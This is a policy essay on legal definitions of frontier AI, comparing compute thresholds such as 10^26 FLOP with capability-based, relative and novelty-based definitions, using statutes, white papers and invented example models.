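# Are compute thresholds a development-path or a critical-capability definition of frontier AI?

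## Frontier models, training compute and what a legal definition has to do

A frontier model is one of the most advanced general-purpose artificial intelligence models of its day. Since 2023, governments in the United States and the European Union have written rules that apply only to such models, largely out of concern that they could help someone cause serious harm. Such a rule can define the models it covers by how they were built, such as any model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP (arithmetic operations), or by what they can do, such as any model able to help a non-expert make a biological weapon. These tests can cover different models, since a model trained with a lot of compute might be useless for weapons work, and one trained with less compute but better methods might be good at it. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, a legal paper, records that President Biden's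 Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 contained a version of each test. The question is whether a compute threshold defines frontier AI by how developers build it, as its wording suggests, or by dangerous capability, as its purpose suggests.

### Models, parameters, tokens and FLOP

An AI model of this kind is a very large mathematical function. Its parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and a large model has hundreds of billions of them. Its training data is mostly text, split into tokens, which are words or parts of words. During training, the model predicts the next token, and an algorithm then shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. This process repeats over trillions of tokens.

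A foundation model is a model trained on broad data that people can adapt to a wide range of tasks. The model behind a general chatbot qualifies, but a model that only forecasts the weather does not. "Frontier model" is harder to define. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), a white paper with authors from AI companies, universities and think tanks, uses the term for highly capable foundation models that could have capabilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. It says "could" because many of the precautions it proposes apply before anyone knows whether a model is dangerous. *What Are Frontier AI Models?* (Sexton, 2026), a memo for policymakers, uses the term more loosely for the models at the state of the art at a given time. Sexton counted seven in May 2026, from seven companies, without considering whether they were dangerous. So even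 outside the law, it is unsettled whether danger is part of the term's meaning.

FLOP stands for floating-point operations. Each operation is one calculation, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers with a decimal point. Sexton compares the count to the number of times the beads move on an abacus. FLOP is easily confused with FLOP/s, which measures a chip's speed in operations per second. Compute thresholds apply to the total number of operations, so a slow cluster of chips running for a year and a fast one running for a month can use the same training compute.

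### Estimating the compute of a training run

For a language model there is a simple estimate, which the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) also give to developers:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. For each token, the forward pass uses each parameter in roughly one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass, which computes how to change the parameters, takes about twice as many operations. The total is about six operations per parameter per token, which is where the 6 comes from.

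Take an invented model with 500 billion parameters and 20 trillion training tokens:

C ≈ 6 × (5 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13) = 6 × 10^25 FLOP

The invented model is above the EU's legal threshold of 10^25 FLOP and below 10^26, the usual threshold in American law. Its developer could exceed the American threshold by training it on a little more than 33 trillion tokens instead of 20 trillion. The calculation uses no information about what the model can do. One of the small models in the Commission's worked examples has 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens, which gives about 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP, roughly 1/800 of the invented model's total.

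A developer can also estimate training compute from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by the running time in seconds, each chip's peak speed and the share of that speed actually achieved. The Commission puts the peak speed of an H100, a widely used AI chip, at 989 trillion operations per second. At half that speed, 20,000 H100s would need about 70 days to train the invented model.

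Both methods are approximate. The formula suits "dense" language models, which use every parameter for every token. For models that use only some of their parameters for each token, N must be the number used. The formula also covers only one training run, but developers use more compute for later fine-tuning and for generating artificial training data. The Commission accepts estimates accurate to within 30 per cent. That margin makes no difference for the invented model, but a developer planning a run of 9 × 10^24 FLOP could not be sure whether the run would cross the EU threshold.

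### Scaling laws

Regulators take an interest in a count of arithmetic operations because of scaling laws. A scaling law is a regularity, found by experiment, between the resources that go into training and the performance that comes out. In its simplest form:

L = a × C^(−b)

In the formula L = aC^(−b), L is the model's average error in predicting the next token (its "loss"), C is training compute, and a and b are positive constants that researchers fit to the results of many training runs. The error falls smoothly as compute rises, with diminishing returns. If b is 0.05, for example, ten times as much compute multiplies the error by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, which is a cut of 11 per cent. Cutting the error by another 11 per cent requires another tenfold increase in compute. Fuller versions of the formula add a floor below which the error cannot fall, since nobody can predict text perfectly.

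In practice, models with lower error have also had wider abilities. Anderljung and colleagues report that more training compute has reliably led to better performance on many of the tasks developers train models for, and on many similar ones. This is the reason to think that 10^26 FLOP might indicate something about capability. But the scaling law concerns the prediction of tokens, and the same white paper warns that a model's loss is an unreliable guide to its performance on any individual task. A regulator could know the invented model's compute exactly and its loss quite closely, and still not know how well it would guide a beginner through a laboratory procedure.

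### What a definition does in a statute

A statutory definition determines who has duties and when those duties begin. Schuett (2019), in *Defining the scope of AI regulations*, divides the scope of a regulation into what it regulates, whom it binds, where it applies and when. In frontier AI law, what is regulated largely determines who is bound, because the duties usually fall on whoever developed a model that meets the definition. For example, California's SB 53 applies to companies that "trained or initiated the training" of a frontier model, and classes those with annual revenue above $500 million as large developers (Future of Privacy Forum, *California's SB 53*). Because initiating training is enough, a company can come under the law when a training run starts, before there is a finished model to test.

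If a legislature used the term "frontier model" without defining it, companies would have to guess whether the rules applied to them. According to *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, the likely result is that some would comply out of caution with rules that did not bind them, and others would break rules they thought did not apply. Judges would also have to guess what the term meant. Matthijs Maas's 2023 review of terminology, *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, points out that courts in many jurisdictions read legal terms by their ordinary meaning, which may differ from what experts mean.

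### What makes a legal definition a good one

Schuett sets out six requirements for legal definitions, drawn from EU and American law and from good legislative practice. A definition should not be over-inclusive or under-inclusive, and it should be precise, understandable, practicable and flexible.

A definition is over-inclusive if it covers cases that the regulation's aim gives no reason to cover. Schuett traces the requirement to avoid over-inclusiveness to the principle of proportionality, under which EU measures may not go further than their objectives need. For example, the European Commission treats training compute above 10^23 FLOP, together with the ability to generate language or certain kinds of images and video, as a sign that a model is general-purpose. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP only to transcribe speech would meet that test despite being limited to one task, so the Commission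 makes an exception for such cases.

Under-inclusiveness, the opposite fault, leaves out cases that should have been covered and makes the regulation less effective. Maas's review gives an example from the 1960s, when the drafters of the Outer Space Treaty wanted to keep weapons of mass destruction out of space and so banned placing them "in orbit". The Soviet Union then developed a system that could send nuclear weapons through space without, strictly speaking, putting them in orbit.

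Drafters can add a condition to a compute threshold to keep it from covering too few models or too many. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, tried both. Its May 2024 version covered models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP *or* with enough compute that one could reasonably expect them to perform as well as a model trained with that much in 2024. The second test was meant to keep equally capable models covered if better methods produced them with less compute. The final version dropped that test and covered models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP *and* at a cost above $100 million, so that the bill would not reach ordinary developers if compute became cheap enough for them to cross the 10^26 line.

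If a law is meant only to identify large training runs, a threshold of "more than 10^26 FLOP" misclassifies nothing. The threshold can include too much or too little only if the law is really about something else, such as weapons.

A definition is precise if it is clear whether a given case falls under it, and understandable if people without expert knowledge can, at least in principle, apply it. Schuett grounds both criteria in the EU principle of legal certainty and in the American vagueness doctrine, under which a statute fails if people of ordinary intelligence must guess at its meaning. A numerical compute threshold is precise but somewhat less understandable, because most people have never heard of a FLOP.

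A definition is practicable if people can apply it with little effort, using information they typically have. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) similarly proposes that each element of a definition should correspond to something people can observe or document, so that courts and authorities can apply it without deep technical expertise. A definition is flexible if it can accommodate technical progress, which fixed numbers have often failed to do. In the 1990s, American export controls defined a high-performance computer as one capable of 195 million theoretical operations per second. Ordinary computers kept getting faster, and according to Maas's review, the government had to update the threshold six times within a decade.

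Schuett also used the six requirements to compare definitions by technical approach ("how it is made") with definitions by capability ("what it can do"). He judged both kinds precise, understandable and practicable, but found that neither avoided over-inclusiveness or under-inclusiveness. They differed only on flexibility, where capability definitions passed and he marked technical ones "unknown". This narrow advantage for capability probably does not carry over to frontier AI. His technical approaches were methods such as reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, rather than amounts of compute. One of his capabilities was physical interaction with the environment, which a machine either has or lacks, whereas helping a non-expert make a biological weapon is a matter of degree. Someone has to decide how much help counts, how much the person already knows and whether a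 search engine would have done as well, and then run the tests. His marks for precision and practicability therefore look too generous for capabilities of this kind.

### Knowing in advance

A legal definition of frontier AI has to meet one more requirement beyond those on Schuett's list. Anderljung and colleagues argue that, because regulation could cover a model's development as well as its release, it should be possible to determine before training (ex ante) whether a planned model will fall under the rules. They contrast this with ex post features, such as capabilities and test scores, which nobody can observe until the model exists. Maas's review also lists this requirement, under the name "ex ante clarity".

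A law might require a developer to protect a model against theft during training, or to tell a regulator before training begins. If the developer finds out that the law applies only after testing the finished model, it is too late to meet either requirement. Rules about release do not have this problem, because a developer can test the finished model before releasing it.

A compute threshold does well on this score. The developer of the invented model can multiply three numbers months before training starts and see that the result exceeds 10^25. The total is certain only when training ends, but Anderljung and colleagues note that developers plan their compute carefully for technical and financial reasons. The European Commission relies on that planning when it expects developers to estimate the total before the large training run begins and, if the estimate is below the threshold, to keep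 monitoring their compute use in case it rises.

The biological-weapon test works badly because it depends on a capability. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* observes that people generally cannot measure capabilities until after training, which makes it hard to use them to regulate development. A developer could forecast the capability instead, but the legal duty would then depend on the quality of the forecast, which the developer and the regulator might well disagree about.

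## Two ways to define frontier AI, by how it is built and by what it can do

### Four families of definition

The argument over "frontier model" is part of a broader disagreement about how to describe advanced AI. In *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, Maas collected 101 definitions of 69 terms and sorted them into four families by the feature of AI each definition focuses on.

Some definitions describe the form of a system, meaning what kind of mind or machine it is. One example is "artificial general intelligence", roughly an AI that can do whatever a human mind can do, and Maas also includes "foundation model". Other definitions describe the path by which developers might reach advanced AI. Maas counts at least 11 proposed paths, from running existing methods with ever more computing power and data ("scaling") to copying a human brain in software. A third group describes societal impact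 and includes "transformative AI", which would change the world about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. The last group describes critical capabilities, which are particular things that a system could do, or help someone do, with very serious consequences.

Definitions by form and by impact are of little use for frontier AI law, because a model can be dangerous without resembling a human mind, and nobody can be sure that a model is transformative until it has spread through the economy. That leaves development-path definitions, which Maas calls "development-based", and critical-capability definitions, which he calls "risk-based".

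Maas sees two benefits in development-path definitions. They keep the debate close to research already under way, and they let lawmakers target the technique that causes a particular safety problem, since different techniques raise different problems. He thinks the second benefit has shrunk now that one technique, scaling, produces such versatile systems. The main drawback is that these definitions are brittle, because they depend on a guess about which path will lead to advanced AI. People who expect scaling to lead there will want to regulate compute. But if progress came from a scientific breakthrough instead, a small team without much compute might suddenly build a very powerful system, and a compute threshold would miss it. Maas calls the compute threshold an "unstable proxy" because it may not match the capabilities of concern reliably or for long.

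Critical-capability definitions start from what people worry about, so they mark the points in AI development that matter most for policy. They are also easier for the public to follow than technical terms, and the narrower ones are fairly concrete. But Maas points out that nobody can list every dangerous capability in advance, and regulators may not know how to classify a model that has an unforeseen one. Someone also has to decide which capabilities matter most, and using a separate term for each danger could confuse people. Experts still disagree about how to turn a capability into a test.

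Maas nevertheless judges critical capabilities the most promising basis for regulation. He seems right about what the law should aim at, but he leaves open the practical problem of how to recognise a dangerous capability before a model exists. Since he wrote, legislators have mostly relied on compute thresholds instead. According to the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, California, New York and Illinois have all settled on 10^26 FLOP, and the EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk above 10^25.

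### "Frontier model" on both lists

The appendix to Maas's review lists "frontier model" twice. Under scaling, he gives two definitions by compute. The first is a foundation model trained with more than some amount of computing power, "for example, 10^26 FLOP". The second covers models within one order of magnitude of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, and sets the threshold at 2 × 10^24 FLOP, one-fiftieth of the first figure. A model trained with 6 × 10^25 FLOP, like the hypothetical one in the previous section, would be a frontier model only by the GPT-4 definition.

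Maas lists "frontier model" again under hazardous capabilities. One definition in this category is based on danger to public safety from abilities such as designing chemical weapons or evading human control. Maas also includes relative-capability definitions, which compare a model with the most capable models of the day, although a model can be ahead of the others without being dangerous.

The 10^26 example on the scaling list comes from Anderljung and colleagues, whose main definition is about dangerous capabilities. In an appendix, they list what a regulator would have to specify to apply that definition: which capabilities are dangerous enough, what a foundation model is, and which development processes could produce a model with such capabilities. For the last of these, they suggest that a regulator could say any foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations "has the potential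 to show sufficiently dangerous capabilities". Maas's entry includes the compute threshold but omits its link to dangerous capabilities.

Anderljung and colleagues offered this as only one option, because nobody could reliably predict before training which models would be dangerous. They also suggested exempting all models trained with less than that same amount of compute, about 10^26 FLOP, to spare small and academic developers.

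Maas's decision to put the example under scaling is defensible, because the words, taken alone, pick out models by how developers built them. The white paper also reports that its authors disagreed about the definition. Some preferred to define frontier *development* as work that aims at new and broad capabilities. One way they considered to make that definition workable was to cover models that use more training compute than any system already deployed.

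The 10^26 FLOP threshold has also been linked to a definition that doesn't mention danger. Schuett's *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* defines frontier models as general-purpose models that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced ones. A footnote adds that a compute threshold could put this definition into practice, and gives 10^26 FLOP as one that others had proposed. The number has therefore been a proxy for possible danger in one paper and for being at the state of the art in another, while on Maas's scaling list it is not a proxy for anything else. The number alone can't establish which of these meanings applies in a law.

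### Purpose, criterion and evidence

A legal rule's purpose, criterion and evidence are distinct. The purpose is what the rule is meant to achieve. The criterion is the fact that legally brings a person or thing under the rule. The evidence is whatever the people applying the rule accept as showing that a case meets the criterion.

Drink-driving laws show the difference. To keep impaired drivers off the road, a legislature could ban driving while impaired. A high breath-test reading would then be evidence of impairment, which a driver could try to rebut by showing that she was driving well. The legislature could instead ban driving above a stated blood alcohol concentration, in which case driving well would be no defence. Both laws have the same purpose, and the police may even use the same device to enforce them.

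For Anderljung and colleagues, the purpose is public safety, the criterion is the potential for dangerous capabilities, and training compute is evidence of that potential. On Maas's scaling list, compute is itself the criterion. The same threshold of 10^26 operations can therefore belong to a critical-capability definition in the white paper and to a development-path definition in the review. A legislature can also adopt a development-path definition entirely out of fear of what models can do without contradicting itself, because its purpose in defining frontier AI can differ from the criterion it uses.

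*Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* describes compute as a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk, and warns that definitions with several layers of proxies tend to drift away from their original purpose. A rule could instead limit risk directly. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) give the example of a rule that the likelihood of cybercriminals using an AI system to cause a given amount of economic damage must not rise by more than a given number of percentage points. They consider such a threshold more principled than a capability threshold, but *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* points out that risk is even harder to measure than capability.

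Leading AI companies have largely converged on a threshold that Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) calls "non-expert uplift". A model crosses it when its help meaningfully reduces the expertise, resources or time that a low-skilled person would need to create a biological threat. The same document acknowledges that information may not be enough, since the person would still need access to a laboratory and dangerous materials. A rule built on this threshold could therefore cover a model that gives excellent instructions to people who have no means of following them. Capability does not always translate into risk, so critical-capability definitions can be over-inclusive too, although they are probably closer to the rule's purpose than a count of operations.

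### Three readings of a compute threshold

A rule that applies above 10^26 FLOP has at least three interpretations, and they have different consequences when a model is more or less capable than its compute would suggest.

Read literally, the rule is a development-path definition: a model is a frontier model because its developer used enough compute to meet the threshold when training it. If the model turns out to be harmless, the definition has not misclassified it, just as a blood-alcohol limit does not misclassify someone who drives well after four drinks. A developer that stops a training run at 9.9 × 10^25 FLOP has legitimately made a model outside the category. If the category includes too many harmless models and excludes too many dangerous ones, the legislature chose a poor criterion and should replace it. The rule's purpose can explain why the threshold is 10^26 FLOP without being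 part of the definition.

On another reading, the definition is about capability, and compute is a convenient way to estimate it. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) takes roughly this view, but with risk in place of capability. It calls training compute an "imperfect proxy for risk", since some models trained with a lot of compute may be of little concern and some trained with much less could pose significant risks. If compute is only a proxy, then including a harmless model above the threshold is an error, and the law ought to contain some way of correcting it. For example, the law might let the developer prove that its model is weak, or let a regulator add a dangerous model from below the threshold.

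When the threshold is 10^26 FLOP, stopping training at 9.9 × 10^25 looks like evasion. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* lists this kind of gaming among the drawbacks of compute thresholds, though Cohere develops AI models and so has an interest in the matter. Maas calls the general danger "governance misspecification", in which a law relies on a proxy for its goal, the proxy diverges from the goal, and the law becomes ineffective or even counterproductive.

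Reading a compute threshold as a proxy for capability requires support in the law itself. If a statute gives developers no way to exempt a model by showing that it is weak, and regulators no way to add a strong model that falls below the threshold, then the statute defines frontier AI by compute, even though capability was the legislators' motive.

A more modest reading treats the threshold as a filter, an easily applied first test that selects models for closer examination without deciding how dangerous they are. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2024) recommends treating it as "a filter and a trigger for further scrutiny". Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* argues for a two-stage system in which compute determines which models developers have to evaluate, and the evaluation results determine which models they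 may release.

A compute threshold used as a filter to decide which models to test should be set lower than one that leads directly to heavy restrictions. Missing a dangerous model is worse than including a harmless one, because the developer of a harmless model only has to do some testing to clear it, while a dangerous model below the threshold is not examined at all.

A compute threshold used as a filter can still define frontier AI in law. A company has to pay for the tests because its model exceeded a number, and if the statute calls models above that number "frontier models", then compute defines the term for that statute. Cohere complains that models above a threshold could attract disproportionate scrutiny while being no riskier than those below it, which would be a pointless complaint if crossing the threshold had no consequences. The filter reading is better understood as the view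 that crossing the threshold should lead to scrutiny of a model, not to a conclusion about its risk. Compute can still be the criterion for which models get that scrutiny.

### Four invented models

The four hypothetical models below show how the two kinds of definition can disagree. In these examples, a compute rule covers any model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, and a dangerous-capability rule covers any model able to provide the "non-expert uplift" described by the Frontier Model Forum. The models were chosen because they are difficult cases, so they don't show how often the rules disagree.

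| Invented model | Compute rule | Dangerous-capability rule |
|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10^26 FLOP, but turned out weak | Covered | Not covered |
| 5 × 10^24 FLOP, distilled from a stronger model, can help a novice make a biological weapon | Not covered | Covered |
| 10^24 FLOP, narrow biology model that can design more dangerous viruses | Not covered | Covered only if the rule extends to narrow models and to help for experts |
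| 9 × 10^25 FLOP, can help a novice make a biological weapon when given heavy computation at the time of use | Not covered | Covered, if testers allow that much computation |

A very large training run can produce a weak model if the developer uses poor data or tries a new method that fails. Only a compute-based definition covers such a model. Requiring the developer to guard it against theft would be reasonable at first, because nobody knew before training that it would be weak. Duties that continue after good tests have found the model harmless are much harder to justify. If the threshold is a filter for choosing which models to test, it has worked as intended. If it is a proxy for capability, the developer should now be able to get the model out of the category. If the threshold is read literally, the model stays in the category because the amount of compute used to train it has not changed.

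If a statute lets a developer exempt such a model by proving that it is weak, the statute defines frontier AI by capability and uses compute as evidence. Otherwise, compute is the criterion. The Center for Data Innovation notes that the EU lets developers rebut its compute-based presumption by showing that their model is less capable than the most advanced ones.

The distilled model is the more worrying case, since the compute rule misses a model that can help make a weapon. Distillation means training a smaller model on the outputs of a stronger one. Suppose the stronger model took 2 × 10^26 FLOP to train. The smaller one picks up some of its abilities with 5 × 10^24 FLOP, a fortieth as much, because most of the compute needed to develop them went into training the stronger model. A rule that counts only the smaller model's own training puts it at a twentieth of the 10^26 FLOP threshold.

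Lawmakers can cover models distilled from frontier models without defining frontier AI by capability. New York's RAISE Act, the state's frontier AI law, originally covered distilled models as well as those above its compute threshold, though the Center for Data Innovation reports that amendments in March 2026 removed the distillation provision. Distillation is a way of building a model, so a rule that includes distilled models is still a development-path definition. Such a rule would handle distillation better than a compute threshold alone, but it would still miss a small model that reached the same ability through better data or methods. A dangerous-capability rule covers both kinds of model, provided that someone thinks to test them.

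Suppose a narrow biology model, trained on genetic sequences with 10^24 FLOP, can propose changes that would make a virus spread more easily but cannot hold a conversation or write an email. It falls below the general compute threshold, which is a hundred times higher. Whether a dangerous-capability rule covers it depends on how the rule is worded. The model might greatly help a trained virologist but be of little use to a beginner, in which case a rule that requires uplift to *non-experts* would not cover it.

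Anderljung and colleagues require a frontier model to be broadly capable as well as dangerous, so their definition excludes narrow models, however harmful. They argue that someone who builds a model to optimise the virulence of pathogens intends the harm or can at least foresee it, and that more targeted regulation may suit such models better.

Executive Order 14110 took a different approach to narrow biology models. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* records that the order set a threshold of 10^23 FLOP for models trained primarily on biological sequence data, alongside its general threshold of 10^26. The hypothetical model exceeds the lower threshold by a factor of ten. The only sensible explanation for setting that threshold a thousand times lower is concern about what models trained on such data might do. The criterion is still a development-path one, however, because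 the amount of compute and the type of data are both facts about how a developer built the model.

The last model sits just below the threshold and gets much of its strength after training. A developer can let a model work on a problem for a long time before it answers, or have it make many attempts and keep the best. Either method can produce much better results without changing the model's parameters. Neither counts towards training compute, so the model stays below the threshold however long it works. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) argues that nearly every major AI regulation then in force or in draft relied on the assumption that new capabilities came mainly from ever larger pretraining runs (the initial, large-scale stage of training), and that recent events had undermined this assumption.

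Adding the computation used to run the model to the total would not help much. If this model has 500 billion parameters, producing a token takes about two operations per parameter, or 10^12 FLOP, so an answer that involves a million tokens of reasoning takes about 10^18. The model is 10^25 FLOP short of the threshold and would need to produce about ten million such answers to reach it, though one might be enough to get a novice past a difficult step.

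The dangerous-capability rule can cover this model only if it specifies how much computation testers should use, presumably based on what a plausible attacker could afford. The model might look safe when tested with quick answers, but someone with a large computing budget could get dangerous help from the same parameters. The rule would then include a compute figure, but only to set the conditions of the test. The criterion would still be what the model can do.

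## Definitions that compare a model with the best or best-understood models

Some definitions of frontier AI compare a model with other models, either the best available or the ones regulators already understand. These definitions don't depend on how developers built the model or whether it is dangerous. They are relevant to the compute threshold because one explanation for setting it at 10^26 FLOP is that this was slightly more compute than anyone had used to train a model.

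### Near the best models of the day

*Frontier AI*, the UK government's discussion paper for the 2023 AI Safety Summit, defines frontier AI by relative capability, as highly capable general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". This excludes powerful narrow systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. The definition does not depend on any particular technique, and the paper says that future frontier AI might not use large language models. It also does not mention danger, although the summit was about safety.

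The word "today's" was fine for a single meeting but would cause problems in a statute. If it referred to the day the law passed, the standard would stay at its 2023 level, and ordinary models would meet it after a few years. If it referred to the day someone applied the law, the standard would rise with every major release, and a model could lose its status within weeks.

The Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that AI companies fund through membership fees, defines a frontier model on its *Our mission* page as a general-purpose model that outperforms all others that have been widely deployed for at least 12 months. The comparison can use ordinary benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) or assessments of high-risk capabilities. The Forum wrote this rule to decide who could join, and made it wider than the current state of the art so that more organisations could contribute.

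Suppose model A comes out in January 2027 as the best in the world, and a better model B follows in June. A stays a frontier model until June 2028, when B has been available for 12 months. If nobody released anything as good as A, A would remain a frontier model indefinitely.

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose independent audits of AI companies and use a very similar rule. They count general-purpose AI as frontier AI if its scores across a wide range of benchmarks are "no more than a year behind the state-of-the-art". Their definition covers both models and whole systems, including the software and tools around a model. They prefer capability to compute or spending because capability is more directly related to risk. They also argue that, other things being equal, the most capable systems are the least understood because they are new.

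A useful side effect of the 12-month delay is that a developer can know the standard before it starts training. If it plans to train and release a model within nine months, that model will have to beat only models that were already on the market three months before it started. The developer still has to forecast how good its own model will be.

The number of models such a rule covers depends on the pace of progress. When benchmark scores rise quickly, many systems beat last year's best and qualify. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that a slowdown would leave very few in scope. Either change may have nothing to do with how dangerous the systems are. A relative rule would also cover at least one model even if every model were harmless, because there is always a best one.

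The four invented models from the previous section fare as follows under the twelve-month rule:

- The weak model is out, despite its 2 × 10^26 FLOP, because year-old models outperform it.
- The distilled model is in only while it beats everything that has been available for a year, which may not be for long, if at all. The Forum's wording might let it in on the strength of its weapons-related scores alone.
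- The narrow biology model is out, because it is not general-purpose.
- The model just below 10^26 FLOP is probably in, if the tests allow the heavy computation that makes it strong.

Three of these models could help someone make or improve a biological weapon. The rule reliably covers at most one of them, and only because that model is also good at most other things.

### What regulators do not yet understand

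If the worry about new models is that nobody understands them, a law could define frontier AI directly by that lack of understanding. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* calls such a criterion an "epistemic element". It would separate well-understood models, which pose only known risks, from poorly understood ones, which might pose unfamiliar risks.

The precedent is an American chemicals law, the Toxic Substances Control Act, which the paper describes as prohibiting companies from manufacturing a "new chemical substance" without a licence. The Environmental Protection Agency keeps a list of substances that companies make or have made in the United States, and any substance not on the list counts as new. The list shows which substances regulators are familiar with, not which are safe, so some listed substances may be dangerous.

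Under an epistemic definition, a model would count as a frontier model until regulators had learned enough about its capabilities and risks. It would then leave the category, even if they had found it dangerous, and they would have to regulate it under rules written for that particular danger.

Deciding which models are unfamiliar is difficult. The paper suggests either relying on a proxy or authorising a regulator to classify models by a set procedure. Chemicals are easier to classify because a new batch of a listed substance is still the same substance. Developers constantly modify their models, so someone would have to decide how much change makes a model new.

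*Defining “Frontier AI”* (Van Arsdale and Frazier, 2023) compares relative definitions of frontier AI to the way the US Food and Drug Administration approves generic drugs. The manufacturer tries to show that its product is similar enough in composition and risk to an approved drug to deserve a less rigorous review. An AI developer could likewise try to show that its model is similar enough to a familiar one.

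Anderljung and colleagues describe an option that combines comparison with safety testing. The regulator would identify the most capable broad models shown to lack sufficiently dangerous capabilities, and regulate only models more capable than these. They reason that if a model is safe, any model expected to perform worse should be safe too. The threshold would rise as more models passed, so the rule would cover fewer models over time.

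The twelve-month rule could drop a dangerous model that the option in Anderljung and colleagues would still cover. Suppose regulators score general capability out of 100. The best model shown to be safe scores 60, a model known to be dangerous scores 70, and the newest model scores 90. The twelve-month rule would drop the dangerous model once the newest had been available for a year. The other option would keep it covered, because its score is above 60 and that cutoff rises only when a better model is shown to be safe.

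But suppose the newest model then passes its safety tests because its developer removed all the virology from the training data. The line rises to 90, and the model that scored 70 is no longer regulated, though it is as dangerous as before. The option works only if danger rises with general capability, which it doesn't necessarily do.

Anderljung and colleagues raise a related problem. One model might have used more compute and data than another, while the second used a better algorithm or dataset. The second model could be risky merely because it is different. A regulator would have to tell trivial differences from dangerous ones, perhaps using confidential information that is hard to interpret. The white paper cites another definition that reflects this concern. It requires a frontier model to be both close to the most capable existing models and different from other models in scale, design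 or mix of abilities.

### 10^26 FLOP as the edge of tested territory

A compute threshold can serve as a rough proxy for how unfamiliar a model is. According to *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, this was at least part of the reason for the 10^26 threshold in Executive Order 14110 and California's SB 1047. The most capable models of the time had used 5 × 10^25 FLOP or less, so a model trained with 10^26 FLOP would go significantly beyond familiar models.

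On this reading, the threshold of 10^26 FLOP roughly separated the models people had already used from those nobody had built. People could support it without believing that models become dangerous at that size, which they could not test because no such model existed. In 2023, Anderljung and colleagues thought that no broadly capable model yet appeared to have sufficiently dangerous capabilities, but that it would be prudent to assume the next generation could have them.

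The step was fairly small, since 10^26 is only twice 5 × 10^25. In the scaling law from the first section, with b at 0.05, doubling the compute reduces the model's error by about 3 per cent. But error is a poor guide to particular abilities, and according to the UK government paper, nobody could reliably predict which specific capabilities a model would gain from more compute. A small margin above the largest known runs was therefore a reasonable place to start looking, though 2 × 10^26 would have been about as easy to defend.

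This explanation does not account for the link between the EU's threshold and what the EU calls "high-impact capabilities". The threshold, 10^25 FLOP, was below the largest training runs of the time, so it covered models that people were already using.

On the novelty reading, the 10^26 threshold marks untested models, so it should rise as developers build larger models and regulators learn what those models can do. If the threshold is instead a proxy for dangerous capability, it should fall, because better algorithms produce the same capability with less compute. Anderljung and colleagues suggest lowering the threshold by a formula based on new models' benchmark results, much as American law adjusts sums of money for inflation.

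A regulator with the power to change the compute threshold would have to know which of these purposes it serves. Executive Order 14110 told the Department of Commerce to update its technical conditions regularly, and SB 1047 would have let a state agency set a new compute figure from 2027. The power to update a threshold doesn't determine whether it should be raised or lowered. If nobody changes the threshold, it stops marking novelty once regulators have studied a few models above it, and it then needs another justification.

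Even when it is first set, a compute threshold captures only one kind of novelty. For example, a threshold of 10^26 FLOP misses a model trained with 10^25 FLOP using an entirely new algorithm.

### Dangerous models behind the frontier

The most serious objection to relative definitions is that a dangerous model stops being a frontier model when better ones appear. Suppose model A, released in January 2027, can help a novice make a biological weapon. Under the twelve-month rule, it leaves the category in June 2028, a year after model B came out, even though it is still just as useful to the novice.

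*Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* warns that writing a relative definition into law would leave a regulatory gap around harmful capabilities that are no longer at the frontier. Maas adds that a model might show nothing hazardous in its first evaluations but become harmful later, after people reuse it or combine it with other tools. By then it might no longer be a frontier model.

Maas reports that Seger, Dreksler and colleagues preferred the term "highly capable foundation models" to "frontier" in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023), for similar reasons. One definition of the term in his review requires high performance across a broad range of cognitive tasks, often as good as a human's or better. Human ability changes far more slowly than the AI frontier, so a model would not lose its status just because a rival released a better one.

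A model can become less of a threat as society's defences improve, and Anderljung and colleagues note in their white paper that this could change which models count as frontier AI. But those defences won't necessarily be ready a year after a competitor's product goes on sale. Anderljung and colleagues also expect the scope of regulation to widen in one respect, because once some dangerous systems are known, regulators could identify training runs likely to produce the same capabilities, even if the resulting models are well behind the state of the art.

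Maas also objects that a moving frontier would require constant updates to regulation. This seems a lesser problem, because a rule such as "within a year of the best" does not need amending when a new model comes out, although someone has to run the tests and announce which models qualify.

American rulemaking procedure could still make this approach awkward. Van Arsdale and Frazier report estimates that a federal agency takes between six months and more than four years to issue a rule, with an internal FDA average of three and a half years. If an agency needed a new rule for each change, its definition of the frontier would usually be out of date. If its regulation relied on an outside technical standard, the agency would also have to name a particular version, so it could not simply adopt whichever benchmarks experts currently favoured.

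Congress and agencies can get around both problems. Congress can write future versions of a standard into a statute, as it did when it defined "drug" by reference to the United States Pharmacopoeia. It can also allow faster procedures, and agencies can sometimes skip the usual ones for good cause. For decades, one agency issued weekly limits on the volume of farm produce because it could not predict the market and the weather more than a month ahead.

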